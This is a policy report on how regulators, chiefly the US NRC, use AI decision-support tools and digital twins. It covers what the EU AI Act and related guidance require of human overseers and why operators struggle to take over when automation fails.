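# Human control of AI decision-support tools in regulatory assessment: staff takeover and trust in digital-twin outputs

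## What do AI tools and digital twins do in regulatory assessment?

In regulatory assessment, a regulator examines evidence to decide whether to approve an activity or product, refuse it, or set conditions on it. For example, a nuclear regulator examines a utility's safety analysis before letting a reactor run at higher power, and a medicines regulator examines trial results before a drug goes on sale. Most of the evidence comes as documents, and the people who read them are accountable for the decision.

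In 2025 and 2026 several regulators began giving their staff AI decision-support tools, which supply findings, predictions or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. One example is a chatbot that finds past rulings. A digital twin can also be a decision-support tool. It is a computer model of a particular real system, updated with data from that system and used to monitor it or predict its behaviour. Regulated firms use both chatbots and digital twins, so a regulator's staff may soon use one AI tool to read text that another drafted about a plant that a third monitors.

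In *Artificial intelligence for the support of regulator decision making* (2020), written before today's chatbots, Kortelainen, Zeb and Ailisto examined where AI could help Finland's nuclear regulator. They proposed research on managing knowledge, engineering design and detecting faults in plants. They also cautioned that nuclear safety work runs in chains through several organisations, so anyone choosing one part to study has to understand how the others work too.

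### One application, from submission to decision

The owner of a US reactor who wants to run it at higher power, a change known as a power uprate, needs a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Nakanishi, an NRC branch chief, laid out the steps in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* at an agency workshop in September 2025. The owner submits an application after some talks with the staff, who first carry out an acceptance review to check that it is complete enough to work on. The staff then carry out a detailed technical review, which spans about 120 technical areas and 17 branches of the agency. Reviewers draft a safety evaluation, leaving gaps where information is missing, and formally ask the applicant for that information. They fill the gaps once the applicant responds with supplements, and the final safety evaluation supports the decision.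 The NRC aims to complete the whole process in under twelve months.

Applicants can use AI to draft licensing documents before the regulator sees them. The Department of Energy (2026) described a demonstration in which Gordian, a tool from the firm Everstar, turned an existing safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into part of an NRC licence application. It generated 208 pages in a day and listed the information still missing. The department estimated that a team would normally need four to six weeks, but the one day doesn't include the expert's check afterwards. In Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), a department spokesperson said the expert found the text to be what one would expect of a "Revision 0 document", meaning a first issue. That is a decent result for a day's work, but the department gave no count of errors and was still developing a rubric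 to grade the tool. Owners of running plants can also use AI tools. In August 2026, the company Atomic Canyon launched a virtual assistant for the US nuclear fleet, developed with the industry's own bodies, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026).

After an application arrives, NRC staff can use the agency's own chatbot, SimplifAI. Its "Companions" are versions built for one job each, with standing instructions, a curated set of documents and ready-made prompts. Nakanishi showed two prompts from the Companion for project managers. One is for a one-page plain-language summary of the plant's current licence, the changes the owner wants and the reasons for them. The other is for a table that sorts each numbered section of the application into bin 1, 2 or 3 under the NRC's guidance on graded review (in which reviewers spend more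 effort on some sections than on others) and gives the criterion behind each choice.

Nakanishi called this Companion useful for routine, administrative tasks. That description fits the summary better than the sorting. A poor summary wastes some of a project manager's time, but a section sorted into the wrong category may get less scrutiny than it needs, because the person best placed to notice the mistake has been told not to examine that section closely.

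In the technical review, the possible uses are closer to the judgment itself. NRC staff were working on prompts that compare an application with precedents, check it against the questions reviewers asked in past cases, pull out the relevant parts of the licensing basis (the requirements and commitments that bind a plant) and supply templates for the written evaluation. As of September 2025, they were still testing these with reactor and containment reviewers on live applications. Nakanishi also said the staff were asking which of the old questions were still necessary and what a safety evaluation should look like today. A tool that checks new applications against old ones will repeat outdated practices unless someone removes them first.

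Checks of this kind can produce wrong answers that look orderly. Slides that the NRC published describe errors in what appears to be a language model's answer about NEI 96-07, the industry guidance that plants follow when they decide whether a change needs the NRC's approval. The answer had four screening questions where the guidance has two, and it confused them with criteria from another phase of the process. A reader who did not know the guidance would have had no reason to doubt the answer. The presenter's remedy was to split the first determination alone into more than 20 steps, with over 80 separate calls to a language model.

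Questions and answers between applicant and regulator take up much of a review. In *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) proposed placing AI agents between the two, with one path for lightweight exchanges and another for formal requests for information. He estimated that reviews would take 65% less time and up to 77% less labour, but these are his own projections for a system that no regulator has adopted. He made adoption conditional on commitment from both industry and government.

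Simulation is used wherever the case depends on calculated temperatures and pressures. One example on the agendas of the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* is an international benchmark of machine-learning predictions of critical heat flux, the heat load beyond which boiling water stops cooling the fuel properly. An owner asking to raise a plant's power has to stay clear of that limit. Tools that flag anomalies are used mostly in the years after the decision, when the regulator monitors how the plant behaves. The same agendas list NRC work on automatically identifying plant event reports that involve human performance, and a study of how to analyse the safety of machine-learning systems that monitor equipment.

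### Operators and reviewers

The people who have to cope when one of these tools fails may be operators or reviewers. An operator, such as a control-room operator or a pilot, runs a regulated installation. A reviewer works for the regulator and judges submitted evidence.

Regulatory assessments cover a plant's operators. If the plant's safety depends on an operator noticing that an automatic system has gone wrong and stepping in, the regulator's reviewer must judge whether the operator will manage it. In this report, takeover means that a person takes on a task that a tool or automated system was performing and completes it adequately in the time available. Reviewers who work with AI can also face a takeover, for instance when a tool that is comparing an application with its precedents turns out to be unreliable halfway through and the reviewer has to do the rest by hand.

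People have much less time to judge an AI tool's output in some of these situations than in others. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) distinguishes work inside what he calls the control loop, the functions that directly influence the state of a plant in real time, from work outside it. AI could filter alarms for control-room operators, who work inside the loop, suggest a diagnosis or guide them through a procedure, but they would have to judge its output while the plant kept changing. Bye expects human oversight to be easier for maintenance engineers and people who search old event reports, because they work outside the loop and have time to think through what an output implies.

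Reviewers belong on that slower side because they have months, while an operator may have minutes. Their mistakes can still cause harm. Bye notes that off-line maintenance can leave latent failures, which are weaknesses that go unnoticed in a plant until something exposes them. A reviewer who accepts a wrong analysis could also leave one, and an operator who had no part in the review might have to deal with it years later. Bye also warns that a tool can move from the slower side to the faster one. A program that searches past events for engineers raises few regulatory concerns, but if it is connected to the control room as a live adviser, it needs the same treatment as any other system in the loop.

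### What makes a model a digital twin

The NRC, in *Digital Twins*, describes a digital twin system for a nuclear plant as four elements:

1. the plant itself;
2. the twin;
3. the data that flow from the plant to the twin;
4. the actions and recommendations that flow from the twin back to the plant.

A digital twin of a cooling pump might use vibration and temperature data from sensors to estimate how worn the bearings are, and an engineer would then receive advice to replace them at the next shutdown. A twin's output may also be just a diagnosis or a picture on a screen, or it may be a control signal. The NRC includes autonomous operation among the uses that twins might one day support. A control signal changes the engineer's role from deciding whether to follow advice to interrupting an automatic action if necessary.

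The third element separates a twin from an ordinary simulation. An engineer who simulates a pipe break chooses the starting conditions and runs the model, and the result can be excellent even if the plant was never in that state. A twin has to maintain what the NRC calls state concurrence, which means that it keeps updating so that it accurately represents the present condition of the real system. Both may use the same equations. If a sensor drifts or the data stop arriving, the twin degrades into a simulation that no longer matches the plant, though the screen may look the same as before. The NRC also asks that the twin yield insights that were impossible or impractical to get without it.

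Unlike a digital twin, a language model produces text from patterns it has learned in other text and from any documents a user supplies. SimplifAI works from the NRC's documents and has no data feed from any reactor. To check a summary, a reviewer has to go back to the document, which is the work the summary was meant to save, whereas an engineer can compare a twin's forecast with what the pump does next.

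Bye draws a related distinction between machine-learning algorithms and language models. Engineers can, to a certain extent, validate a machine-learning algorithm to give the same output for the same input, and so treat it much like other software. Language models can make things up, so he thinks nobody can trust them completely. A developer may be pleased with correct answers 94% of the time, while nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. That level of accuracy is too low for many control-room uses, but six wrong answers in a hundred may be tolerable in regulatory review if the reviewer finds them. Whether reviewers do so depends on how they work and can't be determined from the tool's accuracy alone.

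The NRC's work on digital twins is still research. Idaho National Laboratory led an 18-month project with Oak Ridge National Laboratory on whether twins could be viable in regulated nuclear plants, and NRC staff have since studied narrower uses such as condition monitoring. A nuclear reviewer is therefore more likely to encounter a twin in evidence submitted by others than to use one as an assessment tool. Outside nuclear regulation, the Environment Agency in England has its own twin for the Humber.

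### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Engineers who say they trust a system often mean that it performs well. Bye prefers to call that trustworthiness and keep "trust" for the user's state of mind. From here on, trust means a user's attitude that a tool will help them reach their goal under uncertainty. Trustworthiness means the set of properties that justify trust in a tool for a stated use.

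Suppose a reviewer asks a chatbot whether a plant's licence already requires a certain valve test. The chatbot's answer is yes, and the reviewer believes it, but the licence contains no such requirement. A week later, having discovered the error, the reviewer asks about another test and dismisses the correct answer, even though the tool is just as trustworthy as it was the week before.

Reliance is different from both. It is what the user does with an output, which may be to accept, check, change or reject it. A reviewer may distrust a tool but accept its output because a deadline is close, or trust it but check every line because a procedure requires it. Asking reviewers how they feel about a tool therefore won't show what they do with its outputs.

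### What regulators were using by late 2026

In August 2023, the NRC's *Inventory of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases* (2023) reported no AI uses. A later staff report identified 36 potential uses, according to FedScoop's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff recommends AI framework, identifies potential use cases*. In August 2025 the NRC introduced SimplifAI, an AI tool that staff are free to ignore. It runs on an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents instead of the web, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026).

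By November 2026 the agency's public list, the NRC's *How We Are Using SI*, had four entries. It gave SimplifAI and Microsoft's Copilot as deployed. A shared government service called USAi, and tests of ChatGPT Enterprise and Google's Gemini, were at the stage before deployment. All four are language-model tools, and in the January version, the NRC's *How We Are Using AI*, all four stood at the same stages. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence". The agency adopted the term after an executive order of September 29, 2026, and the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes clear that it covers the same systems as before.)

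That list is a poor guide to reviewers' daily work. Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, told FedScoop in March 2026 that the agency had grouped its many uses of AI into four entries, and that most were still pilots. So although the chatbot is listed as "deployed", a particular use of it, such as screening a power uprate, may still be experimental. *NRC's AI Journey* (Flanders and Sall, 2025) described plans for an acceptance-review tool and pilots of AI agents for 2026. Neither has its own entry in the November list, so their status is unclear.

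In June 2026 Sall, an NRC official, said that AI was shortening the agency's reviews, by months according to *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026). She was describing her own agency's programme, and her claim concerns speed. *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, by the agency's chief AI officer, Flanders, promises performance indicators under seven headings, including productivity, adoption, data readiness and public confidence. No heading is devoted to the accuracy of the tools' outputs or to whether staff catch the errors. The NRC does insist that AI is no substitute for professional judgment, and Nakanishi wanted a human in the loop at all times.

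Other nuclear regulators seem to be at a similar point. In March 2026 the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body within the OECD, held a workshop for regulators' staff and AI experts from 15 member countries and international organisations. Participants presented tools for summarising, finding information in regulatory documents and enhancing simulations. The workshop is good evidence of wide interest in such tools. It is weak evidence that they are widely deployed, because the NEA described them as "under development or already in use" without saying which were which. The participants concluded that narrow, well-defined tasks work best. They also concluded that regulators need clear criteria for success, which suggests that many regulators do not have such criteria yet.

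In October 2025, Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, was still building tools meant to help its experts reach decisions faster, according to the Regulatory Innovation Office (2025). The office, the government unit that funds this work, had also awarded £3.6 million that year, through a fund for regulators' AI capability, to help regulators adopt similar tools.

Financial regulators already watch markets with AI, monitoring exposures and communication, according to Davis's *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (December 4, 2026). The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced in October 2026 that it plans to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervision and intervenes sooner, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) summarised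 a draft speech by the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, for a City of London dinner on October 22. In it, he said AI agents could review cases, bring together firms' returns and intelligence, and flag gaps or worrying details for staff. He gave no timetable, and he left judgments about AI-driven market manipulation and risks to the financial system as a whole with human specialists.

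## What do rules and official guidance require of the human overseer?

Regulators that adopt AI tools usually promise to keep a human in the loop, as the NRC does. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, goes further and lists what that human must be able to do with systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The article doesn't bind anyone yet, and it will cover fewer of the tools used in regulatory assessment than its wording suggests.

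### The five abilities in Article 14

The main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must supply a system that enables the overseer to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that the provider can build the oversight measures into the system or leave them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to put in place. Article 26 separately requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A provider can therefore meet its duty with a system that a particular overseer still can't control, so a list of the system's features is poor evidence of that overseer's ability to control it.

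The overseer must first understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies. A training certificate is weak evidence of that understanding. A better test would be to give reviewers a set of cases and check whether they can predict which ones the tool will probably get wrong. For example, an engineer who understands a digital twin of a pump would expect worse forecasts at a flow rate not covered by the model's data.

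Article 14 also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system supplies information or recommendations for decisions people make. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for evidence. A reviewer could pass a written test on this bias and still accept a wrong output, so evidence that reviewers resist it has to come from how often they accept wrong outputs.

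The overall rate at which staff agree with a tool doesn't show whether their oversight is effective. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example. External auditors found that Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That figure is consistent with excellent oversight, if the officers rejected only the 5% that were wrong, but also with hardly any oversight, if they would have followed almost any recommendation.

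The third ability is to interpret outputs correctly. If a tool reports no missing information in an application, it may have checked every requirement, or it may have found no gaps in the parts it could read. A reviewer who can interpret the output knows which happened and can explain what still needs checking.

The overseer must also be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A log of overrides is the obvious evidence that staff can do this, but a year without any could mean that the tool is accurate, that staff are timid or that a manager disapproves of overrides. Better evidence comes from cases in which someone rejected an output for good reason and the final decision reflected the rejection. Reversal is harder because the output has already had an effect. If a reviewer discovers in March that a finding accepted in January was wrong, they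 need a way to reopen whatever now depends on it.

Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene or to stop the system, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. For a control-room operator, good evidence of this ability would be a timed simulator exercise of the kind the NRC already expects under NUREG-0711, its guide to reviewing human factors in plant design. A reviewer can stop a chatbot by closing the window, but a full takeover also requires finishing the work without it, which is harder and which Article 14 doesn't list as a required ability.

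### Which tools the article covers

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It can be a safety component of a product (or the product itself) that is covered by EU product-safety law and needs a third-party assessment, as many medical devices do. Or it can have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as being a safety component in the running of road traffic, of critical digital infrastructure, or of the networks that supply electricity, heating, gas and water.

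According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft also sets the condition that the organisation using the system must be a "critical entity". National authorities confer this status under a separate EU directive, so the same software could be high-risk at one utility and unregulated at another.

Most advisory tools fall outside the high-risk category because they aren't safety components, a term the European Commission reads narrowly to mean systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. In the Commission's examples, a tool that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown is high-risk, but one that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage so that the operator can switch loads is not. The Commission reasons that the warning is one precaution among several and that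 a false alarm doesn't cause an outage.

That reasoning addresses the less dangerous error, not the case where the tool misses an outage after controllers have grown used to waiting for its warnings. Article 14 singles out over-reliance on advisory tools as something to watch for, yet the draft guidelines exclude many of these tools from the article.

A digital twin used for maintenance may or may not count as a safety component. The Commission's draft excludes a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines because the existing safety systems work independently of it. But it treats detecting maintenance needs as a safety function where neglected maintenance could directly compromise the infrastructure. None of the draft's infrastructure examples concerns a reactor. The classification may also change, because the draft dates from May 2026 and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026),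 which amends the Act, followed in July. Under the amended Act, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component even if its purpose is only to assist users or improve performance.

A regulator's own review tool is probably not high-risk. Annex III covers eight areas, which William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Licensing an industrial installation doesn't fit any of them well. The essential services entry covers people's access to things like benefits and credit, and the justice entry covers courts.

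The preamble to the amendments supports the same reading. It cites tools that assess applications for public permits or licences as an example of "other AI systems" (those outside the high-risk class) in which bias can occur. Preambles don't create duties, but courts use them to interpret the law.

If a review tool did fall within a listed area, its owner might claim the exemption for preparatory tasks. That claim would rarely succeed for the more ambitious tools because, as Cuatrecasas notes, the draft guidelines do not count a system as preparatory if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation. A European version of the NRC prompt that sorts sections of an application by how much scrutiny they need would not qualify. But the exemption only matters within the eight listed areas, so a nuclear regulator could probably use such a prompt without any duty under Article 14.

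It would still have to support its staff's AI literacy, a duty that applies whatever an AI system's risk class. The Omnibus weakened this duty too. Employers must take measures to develop literacy but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

For aviation, the amendments instead require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into account when it writes rules for AI safety components.

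### Dates and the missing standard

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU published the Omnibus on July 24, 2026, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) records, and it entered into force three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), just in time to prevent that. The new dates are:

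- December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure;
- August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by EU safety law;
- August 2, 2030, for high-risk systems that public authorities use and that were already on the market when the requirements began to apply.

Other systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the requirements unless their design changes significantly. A private utility that installs a high-risk tool in 2027 and does not change its design may never have to comply.

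EU lawmakers justified the delay partly by the lack of technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, so the standard on human oversight will largely determine what oversight means in practice, but it isn't finished yet. Until recently, that standard was to be prEN 18229-1, and VDE still described it that way in February 2026. However, the May 2026 draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is titled "Part 1: Logging", and human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN, Germany's standards body, published the English version of that draft on August 7 and took comments until October 7.

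DIN's new draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), addresses some matters that Article 14 leaves open. Its contents list includes clauses on the time available to react, overload, and situations where a person cannot technically intervene in real time. It also includes one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. If the testing clause stays in the final version, providers will need to do more than put a warning in the user manual.

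### American, British and joint nuclear guidance

In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must train and assess the people who use such AI so that they can interpret and act on its outputs. They must also provide suitable human oversight and accountability and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in particular cases.

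Unlike the EU's list of areas, this test could cover a nuclear regulator's review tool. The phrase "principal basis" is hard to apply because it depends on how people use the tool after the agency has classified it. An agency can reasonably describe a chatbot's comparison of an application with past cases as one input among many. But if the reviewers then adopt the comparison without reading the past cases, it has become the principal basis, however the agency described it in its inventory.

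British guidance on "meaningful human involvement" comes from data protection law, which gives people extra safeguards when an organisation makes a significant decision about them without such involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, expects the human to take an active part, not a token one. Reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and they should weigh it against all the available data and any other relevant factors. This guidance describes what a good reviewer does more closely than Article 14 does. However, it protects individuals, so it might apply to a decision on one operator's personal licence but would not apply to one on the reactor.

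The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US set out shared principles in CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They state that the document is neither a requirement nor guidance, but it covers takeover more thoroughly than the binding texts do. The regulators want developers and plant owners to consider how much the human needs to know about the system, how the human or the AI will recognise that intervention is needed, how control will pass from one to the other, and when and how it should return to the AI afterwards. Article 14 doesn't mention that last step. Their suggestions for training cover recognising a failure, taking over, and restoring the AI.

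The regulators explain why reactor operators may find this hard. Operators learn to trust their gauges because the gauges are predictable and a second instrument will usually expose a faulty one. Many AI systems give no comparable view of how they reach an output. Operators may then second-guess everything the system does, or they may stop checking because it usually works and so no longer be an effective backup.

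Their document also sorts AI uses by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. When a failure could significantly affect safety, the regulators distinguish between uses where people can verify the output before anyone acts on it and uses where they can't do so in a reasonable time. In the second group, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to contain its failures.

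### A reviewer with authority but no time

Research on oversight offers a way to compare these texts. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), identify four conditions that an overseer must meet, and the EDPS builds on them:

1. power to intervene in what the system does;
2. access to the information needed to judge its outputs;
3. control over one's own actions;
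4. intentions that fit the role.

The EDPS describes the third condition as agency, and stresses that people may not feel free to override a system if they fear the consequences. The fourth condition can fail even when the other three hold. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records with welfare claims and sent debt notices, staff could in theory override the system and understood it well enough to do so. But management rewarded volume, and many staff processed the notices without proper review.

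Suppose a reviewer may reject any finding that an AI tool makes, but the deadline leaves no time to check the findings. The reviewer has the power to intervene, is conscientious and so meets the condition on intentions, and is free, at least on paper, to act as they judge best. They don't meet the condition on access to information, because they have no time to read the documents they need to judge a finding. An auditor could easily overlook this, since every document is on the reviewer's computer.

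The authority to reject a tool's findings does little good if the reviewer has time to check only a few of them. Suppose the tool makes 100 findings and 94 are right, a level of accuracy that Bye thought might please a developer. A reviewer who checks ten at random will catch, on average, fewer than one of the six errors. Rejecting findings without checking them is no better, since it would discard about sixteen correct ones for every wrong one. The reviewer's best remaining option is to accept nearly all the findings, as would have happened without a reviewer.

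Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the category, but according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

Article 14 doesn't deal with this case well. The provider has supplied a button for rejecting findings and a manual that explains the tool's limits, but the shortage of time arises in the regulator's own office. Any remedy would have to come from the deployer's vague duty to support its overseers. The British test applies more directly, because a person who can't weigh a recommendation against the data is not meaningfully involved. The nuclear regulators' scheme is the most useful here. If nobody has time to verify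 a safety-related output, the tool belongs with those whose outputs people can't verify, even though a human is nominally in charge. The regulator would then have to allow more time or find some other protection against the tool's errors.

### The EDPS's criticism and its proposals

The EDPS's paper discusses a dozen assumptions about oversight that it considers too optimistic. It argues that if rules rest on simplistic ideas of how people monitor machines, the resulting duties may be unclear or insufficiently detailed, which would weaken the safeguards. The paper disclaims any legal interpretation and doesn't claim that Article 14 has this flaw. Article 14 explicitly names automation bias, but asking overseers to be aware of it is optimistic, because the bias may persist in people who know about it. Nor does anything in the five abilities ensure that the overseer has time to use them.

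The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) questions the assumption that a system will hand control to a person when it meets a case it can't deal with. The system may register high uncertainty but carry on because nobody built in a way for it to defer. The EDPS also questions the assumption that a decision isn't automated so long as a human makes it. Where people rely heavily on a tool's recommendations, it wants the deployer to treat the tool as if it were operating autonomously. For a regulator, this would mean asking whether the tool is good enough to decide alone, which is a much harder standard to meet than whether it helps.

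The EDPS also rejects the idea that oversight can make up for a poor system. It cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsuitable cancer treatments while its providers counted on doctors to catch the mistakes. Many doctors lacked the time or the understanding to do so. The paper's source for this is a blog article, so the case illustrates the point better than it proves it. The reasoning holds without the case, because subtle errors are difficult to spot even for a well-trained person.

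Many of the proposed remedies are for the employer to carry out. Overseers should have enough time for the kind of judgment they are making, and should be able to override a tool without fearing for their jobs. Their training should include real examples of the tool's failures. When an error gets through, the organisation should check whether workload, alerts or procedures contributed before it blames the overseer.

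Overseers with good intentions also need their employer's support. The EDPS cites a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that included experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair AI system than from an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Regulatory reviewers face a different dilemma, but an agency that measures productivity and doesn't count the errors its staff catch similarly signals that output matters more than careful oversight.

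Other proposals change the work itself. Overseers can record their own judgment before they see the tool's. A second person can review the first person's decision, or the two can judge without knowing each other's answer, so that the first opinion doesn't influence the second. If there are too many outputs to check them all, the organisation can check a sample and look harder at cases where the risk is high or the tool's confidence is low. Overseers could also be kept alert with a method from airport security, where software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners at once whether they caught or missed them.

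The EDPS also wants outside auditors to examine how much people depend on the tool. It draws on a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to build distrust into the institution. Organisations would have to justify each system in writing, rotate the people who supervise it, and publish the results of their oversight tests.

These measures suit reviewers better than operators, who often have no time to form an opinion before they see the tool's answer. In the high-volume services the EDPS has in mind, sampling may also come too late to prevent harm. A regulator can avoid this by checking its sample before it issues decisions. Staff time is more likely to be the obstacle for regulators, because two independent reviews take roughly twice as long as one and agencies are buying these tools largely to save time.

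## Can operators take control of a plant when its automation fails?

In their joint principles, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators ask developers to plan how control will pass from an AI system to a person. To take over, a control-room operator has to notice that the automation has failed, understand the plant's state, choose an action, carry it out, and confirm that it worked. Trained people can make mistakes at any of these steps.

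In one scenario from *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a simulator study of how operators respond to alarms, a tank's automatic pressure control fails, and the operator has to keep the pressure up by adjusting the nitrogen flow by hand. Then the nitrogen stops while pumps keep sending methanol into the plant, and the pressure falls. An operator who has noticed only the first failure may keep opening the nitrogen valve even though no gas is reaching it.

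### What long monitoring does to each step

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why takeover is hard. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including watching the automation and stepping in when it fails. But an operator who mostly watches gets little practice at stepping in, and gets even less as the automation becomes more reliable. Failures also tend to happen in unusual conditions, when the operator needs more skill than normal.

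People are poor at noticing rare events. Bainbridge cited evidence that nobody can pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Alarms help, but automation can mask a fault. If a tank leaks, a controller may hold the level steady by opening the supply valve further and further, and the operator sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open.

Operators who have been controlling a plant by hand can understand its state more easily because they already know which way it is heading. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A sudden failure may not leave that much time. Deteriorating sensors can also mislead operators about conditions in the plant, and faults in digital control systems are not uncommon, according to the NRC's *Managing the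 Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions on Operator Performance* (2025).

Written procedures help operators choose an action if the procedures' writers foresaw the failure. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) gives an example where they may not be enough. A tube bursts in a steam generator while the radiation monitors that would reveal it are out of order. The remaining signs are slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes. Operators can treat the symptoms by following procedures, but to identify the cause they may need to reason from how the plant works. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve such knowledge easily only if they use it often.

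*SAFECOM*, a Finnish-Swedish NKS project, is studying two gaps in knowledge that could make it harder for operators to take control. Operators may know too little about increasingly complex automation, and they may lose their understanding of the process it controls. Training them on the automation doesn't necessarily improve their understanding of the process, or vice versa.

Skill fade, the loss of ability at a task one no longer practises, also affects how well operators carry out an action, and may affect reviewers too. Bainbridge wrote that an experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. She warned that years of monitoring may leave an experienced operator with the skills of an inexperienced one. When the automation fails, the crew also has to take over all of its work at once,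 by hand.

Handing over control can itself go wrong. At Arkansas Nuclear One, a US plant, an incomplete switch of the control rods from automatic to manual in 2010 led to excessive power within about 40 seconds, according to Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*. These engineering consultants regard inadequate transfer of control as the main hazard of automation. They list several ways it can happen: the request for help comes too late, the operator takes over before understanding the situation, or the machine's self-checks stop before the operator has finished taking over. The list comes from analysing a generic control system, so it doesn't show how often these failures occur.

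A large plant may respond slowly, so operators may have to wait to confirm that an action worked. If the data also arrive late, an operator may repeat an action that was already working and overshoot the target. The NRC lists unstable control by operators among the possible effects of communication delays.

### Time and odds

An operator who gets every step right can still act too late, so the basic test is whether the time required is less than the time available. The time available runs from the moment the automation fails, even if nobody has noticed, until no action can prevent the harm.

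Suppose the controller that keeps a cooling tank full fails, and the water will be too low after 12 minutes. The crew needs three minutes to notice, four to work out what has happened, one to choose a response, two to carry it out and one to see the level recover. That makes 11 minutes, so the crew finishes in time. After a long quiet shift, noticing might take five minutes, which raises the total to 13 and makes the crew too late. Even the 11-minute response leaves no time for a second attempt if the first doesn't work.

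Successful takeover also depends on how often crews complete each step. In another invented example, 95% of crews notice the failure in time, 90% of those diagnose it correctly, and 90% of those then act correctly. About 77% of crews (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90) bring the plant under control, so almost a quarter fail even though each step succeeds at least 90% of the time.

The calculation works only if each rate is measured among the crews that completed the previous step. The 90% for diagnosis applies to the 950 crews that noticed the failure. An analyst who measured diagnosis across all 1,000 crews would get 85.5%, and multiplying that by 0.95 would double-count the 50 crews that missed the failure.

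It is also a mistake to measure each step in a separate test and multiply the success rates. If a trainer tells a crew that a controller has failed and asks for a diagnosis, the crew starts with a clear head and plenty of time. A crew that discovers the failure after eight minutes has to diagnose it in a hurry, so the success rate from the training exercise is probably too high.

### Experiments on people out of the loop

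Researchers describe people who monitor automation without taking part in the task as "out of the loop". Endsley and Kiris, in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Participants who understood the situation less well took longer to decide after the failure. The researchers thought the most likely cause was that people using the automation had taken in information passively. Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) found that people lost more awareness of the situation when a highly automated system failed than when a less automated one did.

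More automation improves routine work but makes people worse at monitoring for failures and reacting to them, according to the review *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025). This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The review also cites a study suggesting that automation may be better able to handle a failure when time is critical, but that a human should usually take over otherwise.

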